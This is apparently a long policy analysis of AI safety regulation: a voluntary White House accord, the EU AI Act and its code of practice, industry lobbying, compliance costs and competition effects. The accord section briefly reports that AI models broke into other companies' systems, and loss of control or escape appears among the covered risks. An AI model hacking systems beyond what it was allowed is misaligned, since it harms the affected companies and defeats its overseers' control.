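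President Trump and the CEOs of AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord, which Trump called "morally binding". It describes "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The auditors would examine whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to try to keep their AI tools from hacking into other systems, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports.

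The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has committed to do:

- By December 31, 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

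The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors might check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the commitments remain voluntary.

The accord still achieves some things sooner than legislation would. Illinois doesn't require audits until 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would give developers at least a year after enactment to comply. The accord also commits Meta, at least morally, to hiring an auditor, although Meta's own policy proposals don't mention audits. But a company that breaks the accord risks only embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

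### Whether voluntary terms delay a statute

Companies may adopt voluntary rules partly to make a law seem unnecessary. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) tested this idea in experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

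A voluntary programme can be worthwhile for a company even if it only slightly lowers the chance of a strict law passing. If the law would cost the company $200 million and the programme costs $5 million, the programme saves money on average when it lowers that chance by more than 2.5 percentage points.

The accord resembles the programmes in the experiments because its terms are modest and most leading American developers signed it. Much as the research would predict, Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. But Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

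The effect on AI rules may be smaller than on environmental rules. The companies signed the accord after their models had broken into other companies' systems, so a promise to behave better may have reassured fewer people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders also still proposed much stricter limits in November, after the accord. The accord is more likely to help opponents of a law who were looking for a reason to wait, particularly in an administration that already preferred light rules.

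Voluntary terms can also make a law easier to pass. SB 53, for example, required the safety plans that companies had already promised at the Seoul summit, so they had little to lose from the requirement. But the promise is probably also part of why the law demanded so little, since legislators faced less opposition if they required only what companies already did. Congress could likewise turn the accord into a law that requires companies to hire auditors but omits the FRONTIER Act's harder requirement that an outsider judge whether their precautions are good enough.

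## Why did most AI developers sign the EU code of practice?

The EU passed the AI Act before offering its voluntary code of practice, whereas the White House accord asks companies for voluntary commitments in a country with no federal law on frontier models. Because the Act binds developers whether or not they sign the code, signing is only a choice between two ways of complying. It therefore reveals much less about a company than endorsing a bill would.

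### The duties in the AI Act

The Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance.

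All providers of these models must document how the models work and give information to businesses that build products on them. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training, as Greece's copyright organisation, OPI, notes.

Developers of the most advanced models have heavier duties because these models may pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

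The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking these rules. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The Commission can also make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. No American state has that power over frontier models.

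### What the code adds

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter is the simplest, since it mainly gives developers a form to fill in. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. It covers risk assessment, safety frameworks, protection against theft and misuse, and incident reporting, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

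The European Commission says in its questions and answers about the code that the code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. Meta disagrees. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

Signing is voluntary, as the Commission says, but Meta has a point that the code asks for more than the Act does. For example, the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them but leaves open who does the testing, while the code generally expects signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators. A company could reasonably believe that its own staff's tests satisfy the Act, and it would give up that argument by signing.

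### How the drafts changed

The Commission began drawing up the code in July 2024. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent experts to write it. More than 1,400 people and organisations took part, and the experts received over 1,600 written submissions and held 40 workshops. They published three drafts before the final version, which was due in May 2025 but came out on July 10, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

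With that many submissions, a change that matches one group's request may have come from another group or from the experts. But some changes clearly suited one side. Earlier drafts required developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, made this optional, and civil-society groups objected. The final code requires these developers to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. They must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but discrimination is still not on the compulsory list.

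The shorter list suited companies, which had complained that the drafts went beyond the Act, but they may not have caused the change. The experts may have decided independently that discrimination fits better under the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

Google's announcement that it would sign is better evidence that industry gained something. Google wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early drafts had. It was still worried about copyright, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets, so the experts evidently hadn't given it everything it wanted.

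The requirement for outside evaluation changed less in the companies' favour. Safety groups wanted it, and the final code kept it with exceptions. A developer can skip it if the new model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. This looks like a compromise, although the published drafts don't show who proposed the exceptions.

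Developers had better access to the experts. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the organisers had held separate workshops for model developers. Some separate contact was probably unavoidable, because the experts needed to know what developers could do. It still gave the companies more chances to argue for a lighter code than civil-society groups had.

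### What a signatory gains

The main benefit of signing is that it makes compliance with the Act easier to prove. A signatory can point to the code, and the European Commission then focuses on whether the company is following it. A company that hasn't signed has to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that it could do this with a "gap analysis", which compares its measures with those in the code. A company that hasn't signed can also expect more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about what it is doing.

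So even a company that rejects the code may have to measure itself against it. This makes refusing to sign less attractive and partly supports Meta's complaint that the code works as more than optional guidance.

The AI Office also promised that for the first year, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything in the code as acting in good faith. Signatories can join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. The Act requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

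However, the code gives companies only partial legal protection. Following it doesn't create a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators assume a company is complying unless someone shows otherwise. Companies can get that status by following the EU's official technical standards.

A company that dislikes the Act might still sign the code to save money. Suppose the Act's basic duties cost a developer €20 million a year whether or not it signs. Following the code would cost another €4 million, while designing its own approach and answering the extra questions would cost €6 million. Signing would save €2 million, so the company would sign even if it had spent years trying to stop the Act, since it can no longer prevent it. If the code's measures cost €9 million instead, perhaps because they suit its products badly, it would refuse.

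OpenAI also hoped, in vain, that California would accept its signature as proof of compliance with the state's own rules.

### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Well-known Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Commission says that most providers of the most advanced models, the group that matters for the safety chapter, have signed.

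The signatories gave different reasons. OpenAI saw the code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Before Microsoft had decided whether to sign, its president, Brad Smith, said he wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*). Google hoped the code would help Europeans get good AI tools but warned that the code and the Act could slow AI in Europe.

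Anthropic came closest to endorsing the code's content. It said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, principles it had long supported. This fits its record in California, where it had given SB 1047 qualified approval. But it would also have made sense for a company without those principles to sign, so Anthropic's other conduct is much better evidence of its views.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter. It argued that other parts of the EU AI Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were too broad, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs EU AI Act’s Code of Practice on Safety*. xAI must still meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties, but it has to show that it complies in some other way.

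This partial signature is more informative than a full one because xAI had to weigh the chapters separately. It accepted the chapter with the heaviest duties for frontier developers and refused the two that apply to all developers. That suggests it objected less to safety rules than to copyright rules, which fits Musk's personal support for SB 1047. The choice could also be purely commercial, since a developer facing copyright disputes might worry that detailed promises about its training data would help the people suing it.

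Meta refused to sign any of the code. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Meta's Joel Kaplan as saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and reports his claim that the code creates legal uncertainty for developers. *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Reuters, 2025) notes that companies that don't sign lose the legal certainty that signatories get. Kaplan and the Commission disagree about whether the code makes developers' legal position more certain, but both could be right. Signing makes it clearer how to satisfy the regulator, but a signatory also has to guess how the regulator will interpret dozens of new promises.

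Refusing to sign brought Meta more paperwork and scrutiny, so its refusal is better evidence of its views than the other companies' signatures are of theirs. Its argument also matches its positions in the United States, where it had objected to "standards that don't exist" in SB 1047 and later rejected any review before release. Meta remained subject to the whole Act, however, so it wasn't refusing regulation as such.

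### Lobbying before and after the Act

OpenAI was trying to narrow the Act well before anyone drafted the code. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had repeatedly told European officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a classification that would have brought much stricter requirements. OpenAI argued that risk depends on use, so a model that can write a poem or screen job applicants should be high-risk only when someone uses it to screen applicants.

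In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved that June gave makers of general-purpose models a shorter list of duties, rather than treating the models as inherently high-risk. Those duties were an early form of the rules that the code now helps companies follow.

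OpenAI and other companies had asked for this result, and there were good reasons for it, since a general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses and its maker can't foresee them all. Still, when OpenAI signed the code in 2025, it accepted duties that had replaced something it feared more, as strategic accommodation would predict.

In the summer of 2025, 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, Bosch, SAP and Siemens, then wrote to the Commission asking it to "Stop the Clock" and postpone the Act. Kaplan cited their letter when he explained why Meta would not sign the code (TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*). CCIA, the trade association whose members include Google and Meta, also called for a pause. Businesses could fairly complain that they had little time to prepare, since the final code came out only three weeks before the duties began (Andrews,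 *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

The Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models. Mistral was among the companies that had asked for two more years, but it signed the code anyway, so a signature is weak evidence that a company wants the law. CCIA's campaign is also a poor guide to its members' positions, because Google signed the code a few weeks later and Meta didn't.

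### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Companies eventually got a delay, but for different duties. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These are AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing whom to hire, or as safety components in products such as lifts.

| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
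|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 |
| Makers of general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Status of the code | The Commission could give it general validity across the EU | The Commission only assesses whether it is adequate |
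| Products that a developer builds on its own model | AI Office supervises if one company made both | AI Office alone supervises, including when sister companies made them, with some exceptions |
| Hidden markings that identify AI-generated content | From August 2026 | From December 2026 for systems already on the market |

The delay helps manufacturers and employers much more than frontier developers. The Omnibus also moved most AI in industrial machinery under separate rules for machines, which suits companies such as Siemens and Bosch. Their letter may have influenced this, but the EU said it delayed the rules because the technical standards companies would follow were late and some countries hadn't set up enforcement authorities.

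The Omnibus did not change the main duties for makers of general-purpose models. ACT, a trade association for app developers and other small technology firms, had asked for relief from these duties. ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) lists the request among those that failed. The request is evidence of what ACT wanted, but not of whether Google or OpenAI privately wanted the same.

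Frontier developers gained a little from the smaller changes. They got four more months to start marking content generated by existing AI systems. They will also deal with one regulator for many of their own products instead of authorities in up to 27 countries. Meta may also have benefited from the change to the code's status, because the Commission can no longer give general validity to a code that Meta rejected.

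Other changes in the Omnibus went against them. It brought in the ban on nudification apps and gave the AI Office detailed powers over the products it supervises. The office can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine its records and question its staff. If a company defies certain orders, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is nearly $7 million a day.

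If large AI developers tried to use the Omnibus to escape the rules on frontier models, they failed. The result fits a more ordinary explanation, that lobbying worked best where officials already had a practical reason to grant companies' requests.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The benefits of signing should matter more now that the Commission can impose fines. On August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), the requests show that the AI Office expects developers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three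 chapters in another way. A company like Meta can therefore decline to sign, but it still has to address what the code covers.

Signing hasn't protected companies from difficult questions either. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more details about their recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. These questions followed serious incidents, so they don't show that the Commission has broken its promise of lighter treatment for signatories. A better test would be whether signatories get fewer routine requests than Meta.

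The value of signing also depends on the chance of a fine. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office has 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. President Trump has also threatened the EU over a fine against Google under a different law. If companies come to expect few penalties, both refusing to sign and signing without fully following the code will look less risky.

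Campaigners worry about the second possibility. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, civil-society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They asked the EU to become better able to check those claims itself, including how much computing power a company has used and what its safety tests found.

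## Do AI safety rules shield large companies from competitors?

Disclosure laws like SB 53 probably have little effect on large companies' competitors. The rules that developers proposed in 2026 could affect them more, especially companies whose models anyone can download. We can assess these effects without knowing why a company backed a rule, because a rule it backed for good reasons may still protect it from competition, and one it backed in the hope of protection may not.

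### Fixed costs and thresholds

Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is fixed. A safety framework for a chatbot with a million users takes about as long to write as one for a chatbot with a billion users, but the larger company can spread the expense over far more revenue.

The next table shows how much difference an exemption makes if a law costs each company $5 million a year (an invented figure).

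| Company's annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost if the law exempts companies below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05% of revenue | 0.05% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $100 million | 5% | Nothing |
| $20 million | 25% | Nothing |

With the exemption, companies just above the threshold are most at risk. They pay 20 times the share of revenue that the giant does, and they may also compete with smaller companies that pay nothing.

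A company might even try to keep its revenue below the $500 million threshold. If complying costs $5 million a year and the company keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, it needs another $25 million in revenue to make up the cost, so it would earn less at $510 million than at $500 million. But a company that doubles its revenue every year gets from $500 million to $525 million in less than a month, so it is unlikely to hold back its growth to avoid the law. If the law cost $50 million a year, the company would need revenue of $750 million to make up the cost, which would take about seven months. A sharp threshold is therefore more likely to discourage growth when the rules are expensive.

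California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now both use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). New York's law leaves out companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), a group that includes most AI startups.

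SB 53 only partly exempts smaller frontier developers. The law firm ZwillGen notes that all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a report with each new frontier model. The report includes the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Most developers would want to tell their customers this anyway.

Legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department recommends changes every year and the legislature decides. The higher threshold made SB 53 less useful for shielding large companies from competitors, because it exempted the mid-sized companies for which compliance would have been a noticeable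 expense.

New York's original RAISE Act used spending instead of revenue to identify large developers. It covered those that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to DLA Piper (2025). That test would include a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which a revenue test would miss. The revenue test puts less burden on newcomers, but it also lets a company build a very capable model before most of the law applies to it.

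Frazier (2026) points out in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that not all startups accept that these exemptions protect them, though he gives no figures. An exempt company still has to work out that it is exempt, and a large customer may ask it for the same documents that the largest companies publish. But these costs are presumably much smaller than the cost of complying.

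### Estimates of what compliance costs

The few published estimates of what frontier AI laws cost aren't very good. The most relevant one comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Its *Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic* asked leading chatbots to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers suggested 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly the work of one full-time employee.

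Rinehart (2025) had used a similar method on other rules for AEI in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and compared their answers with official estimates. One rule was a Biden-era proposal from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that would have required quarterly reports from developers of advanced models.

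| Rule | Estimate for one company | Method | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, before the 2026 amendments | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year | AEI asked chatbots | AEI tends to oppose regulation |
| BIS reporting rule | 333 hours a year | The agency's total of 5,000 hours, divided among 15 companies | The agency was proposing the rule |
| BIS reporting rule | 280–1,140 hours in the first year | Rinehart asked three chatbots | Rinehart thinks lawmakers underestimate costs |
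| BIS reporting rule | $570,000–$815,500 a year | An executive's estimate, given to a trade publication | She runs a crypto-payments company, not an AI developer |

The official figure of 333 hours per company is based on 15 companies having to report, the top of the range of zero to 15 that BIS expected. If only five had to report, the same total would come to 1,000 hours each, which is close to the highest chatbot estimate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA all told the agency that its total was much too low, though their members had an interest in a high number.

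The chatbots' answers differ by a factor of four for the same rule, and chatbots have no obvious source of information about how a developer's lawyers spend their time. Rinehart himself calls all the estimates "heroic". He also cites a review by Congress's auditors that found large errors in official estimates, including one federal estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

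Even so, the RAISE estimate is useful because it is small despite coming from a critic. The estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours would cost about $108,000 to $283,000 at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers. At the $395 an hour that Rinehart quotes as a market rate for some software contractors, the highest estimate comes to $1.1 million.

This range probably applies roughly to both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, because the two are now so similar. It is a poor guide to the EU's code of practice, which generally expects outside evaluation of the most advanced models. There seems to be no comparable public estimate for the code.

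These sums are tiny next to the cost of a frontier model. New York's original threshold of $100 million in training costs suggests what legislators thought it takes to compete. The highest wage-based estimate is 0.3% of that, and even the invented $5 million is 5%. A newcomer that can raise $100 million for computing power won't be deterred by having to hire one more person, and the cost of computing power keeps out far more companies than the cost of compliance does.

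But counting hours of paperwork leaves out what could be the most expensive parts of a stricter law. For example, if a developer expects a new model to bring in $20 million a month and has to wait two months for a test, it loses $40 million in sales. A large company with several successful products can withstand that delay more easily than a challenger with one.

### What happened under EU privacy law

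The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, provides better evidence on competition. It limits what companies can do with personal data, and it applies to small companies as well as large ones.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement, before and after the law took effect. Within a week, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data, and vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

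Concentration can rise this way even if no large company gains a customer. Suppose three vendors have 50, 30 and 20 customers. The sum of the squares of their percentage shares, a common measure of concentration, is 3,800. If the smallest vendor loses half its customers and nothing else changes, the measure rises by 14%, to about 4,320. The larger vendors face less competition but haven't sold anything extra, so a company could dislike a law that increases its market share.

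The GDPR's overall effect had also disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. A study that ended that summer would have greatly overstated how much the GDPR protected large companies from competitors.

Rebecca Janssen and co-authors found larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. The researchers used an economic model to estimate that, in the long run, the law reduced both app use and consumers' benefit from apps by about a third.

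The fall in new apps is probably more worrying than the exits, because many apps in any store have hardly any users, and nobody can predict which new apps will succeed. The result about apps is less certain than the one about vendors. The law affected the whole store at once, so other causes are hard to rule out, and the estimates of long-run losses depend on the model's assumptions.

These GDPR numbers are a poor basis for predicting SB 53's effects. One person can build an app at home, so a few thousand dollars in legal fees may stop them. Nobody builds a frontier model that way, and SB 53 exempts small developers from its main duties. The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, which many apps relied on for income, whereas publishing a safety framework doesn't take away a developer's source of income.

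The comparison is more apt for the EU AI Act's basic duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, because they apply to developers of general-purpose models regardless of revenue.

Small developers that are exempt from safety rules could still lose customers because of those rules. In the vendor study, the websites themselves chose which vendors to drop, perhaps because they feared trouble if a vendor they barely knew broke the law. A bank choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a developer that outside auditors have checked, so an exempt startup would save the cost of an audit but might lose the bank as a customer. If so, small developers should be able to opt into the same audits, and the price of those audits matters.

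### The charge against the 2026 proposals

Much of the dispute is about the threshold of 10^25 operations in Anthropic's June framework. On October 17, after Anthropic's draft of a federal bill leaked, David Sacks posted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He raised the subject again on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) notes that leading models take about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold.

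Sacks is right that 10^25 is no longer the frontier. He is also right about "eventually", because a fixed threshold will cover more and more ordinary models as computing power gets cheaper. But the framework covers only companies that also have AI revenue above $500 million or AI research and development spending above $1 billion. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying that the draft bill "represents the proposals" in the framework. If the draft keeps the revenue or spending condition, it wouldn't affect most startups.

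The next table applies three tests to imaginary companies. The startup spends less than $1 billion on research and development.

| Company | SB 53 and the RAISE Act today | RAISE Act before its amendments | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: $50 million in revenue, $300 million spent on training a model above 10^26 operations | A few basic duties | Full duties | Exempt |
| Mid-sized company: $600 million in AI revenue, $30 million spent on training a model of 3 × 10^25 operations | Exempt | Exempt | Full duties |
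| Giant: $10 billion in AI revenue, models of 10^27 operations | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

Anthropic's test puts little burden on startups but a heavy one on mid-sized companies, which might well be selling cheaper models to Anthropic's customers. So Sacks has identified a real problem but exaggerated how many companies have it. The extra burden is smaller for companies that sell in Europe, where the heavier duties for advanced models already start at 10^25 operations, regardless of revenue.

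Sacks also argued that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, "especially when their product is a single model family". If an outside evaluation cost $1 million per model, a developer with one model would pay $1 million and a company with 40 custom versions would pay $40 million.

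An AI safety law's effect on companies that adapt existing models depends on how it counts computing power. Customising a model normally takes a small fraction of the computation used to train the original. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53 and the RAISE Act count fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) together with the initial training. If a federal law counted all the original developer's computation against whoever adapted the model, even a modest project could exceed the law's computing threshold. Congress could avoid this by counting only the computation a company adds itself.

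Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, objects more to who writes the rules than to the thresholds. He called the large developers' plan a "cartel" in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei's September essay. He agrees that AI needs guardrails. Cohere competes with Anthropic and OpenAI for business customers, so he has his own interest in the matter.

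Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose bond ratings would count under its rules, without publishing how others could qualify. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three approved firms. They later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In Europe, car manufacturers won an exemption from competition law in 1985 by arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

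Anthropic's draft is worryingly similar to the bond-rating system in Gomez's example. According to Bot Mutiny, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. But the barrier in Gomez's example protected the rating firms from competitors, not the companies that issued bonds, so it supports a concern about bad evaluations better than a claim that the rules would protect AI developers from competitors. The rules would protect large developers if there were so few evaluators that those developers booked them all and newcomers had to wait.

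The car precedent is more directly relevant to competition, because Amodei wants developers to agree on a slower pace. Competition regulators are rightly suspicious of such agreements. If rivals all promise to improve their products more slowly, each can spend less on research and worry less about losing customers.

Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. In a post on X, he wrote that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost. That is slightly wrong for SB 53, which imposes basic duties on every frontier developer but exempts those smaller companies from the expensive ones. He added that the testing Anthropic has recommended to the federal government is more rigorous for frontier models than for models behind the frontier. Anthropic's preferred way of pacing the industry would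 also slow only the very best models.

If that happened, the agreement would, unlike a typical cartel, help a rival catch up. Suppose again that a leader is 30 points ahead of its rival and both gain 10 points a month. If the rule slows only the leader, to 5 points a month, the rival catches up in six months. Without the rule, the gap would stay at 30 points. This result depends on the rule exempting the rival, which Amodei describes as Anthropic's preference. But other developers would have a say in any agreement, and they may prefer common standards that every challenger has to meet.

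Amodei also argues that AI concentrates power regardless of regulation, because capability depends so heavily on computing power. He thinks fair institutions can spread that power out again, and compares them to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. The estimates of compliance costs support his claim about what concentrates power. His claim about institutions doesn't answer Gomez, who doesn't oppose institutions but wants to know who will control this one.

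OpenAI has mostly responded to this concern by limiting its proposals to the "handful" of laboratories with the most capable models. In theory, that protects startups, but the next company to approach the frontier would face the full duties just as it became a serious competitor.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files needed to run it, so anyone can download the model, change it and use it on their own computers. Disclosure rules treat such a model much like any other. Its developer can write a safety framework and report incidents for about the same cost as a developer that keeps its model private.

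Power to block releases is different, because the same test can stop one developer's product and not another's. Two developers might have equally capable models, either of which could help someone make a biological weapon. If the first keeps its model on its own servers, filters dangerous requests and watches for misuse, an evaluator might reasonably pass it. If the second wants to publish its model, an evaluator might reasonably fail it, because users could remove any filter and the developer couldn't take the model back.

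Exempting small companies doesn't solve this. A startup that builds its product on a free model doesn't have to take the test itself, but if the model's developer can't publish the next version, the startup may have to pay a company like Anthropic instead. Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, makes roughly this argument in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026), where he says that limits on open models would force commercial users towards Anthropic and its peers. His claim that a ten-person startup couldn't handle the compliance rules is weaker, since a startup that small would almost certainly be exempt.

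The dispute intensified in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter supporting open-weight models. It started with 25 signatories, including Meta and Microsoft, and soon had more than 50, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. OpenAI and Google also signed, with Anthropic the main exception.

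The signatories have commercial interests in how open-weight models are regulated. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Cohere and Meta publish models. OpenAI and Google signed even though they mostly sell access to private models, which compete with open-weight ones. They gave up very little by signing, because the letter opposes restrictions that are only hypothetical.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In his post on X, he supported testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier. These statements are consistent, but the worry remains because a mandatory test could have the same effect as a ban for a model with dangerous capabilities. The models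 most likely to fail would be the strongest ones, which could also take the most business from Anthropic.

How often the government blocked models would depend on the legal standard. Under the leaked draft, according to Bot Mutiny, it could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Most open-weight models would pass easily. The June framework proposed a power to block models that pose a "significant risk" of catastrophe, which would probably stop more of them.

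Anthropic's other demands, such as a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, may protect it more directly. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic argues that this can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, despite limits on the chips they can buy. Distillation also lets a competitor offer similar quality without paying for all the research. The companies that signed Huang's letter disagree with Anthropic about much else, but they too warned against the "misappropriation" of American models through distillation. A rule against it fits the moat explanation better than anything in SB 53, because every leading developer wants one and it would mainly hurt cheaper rivals.

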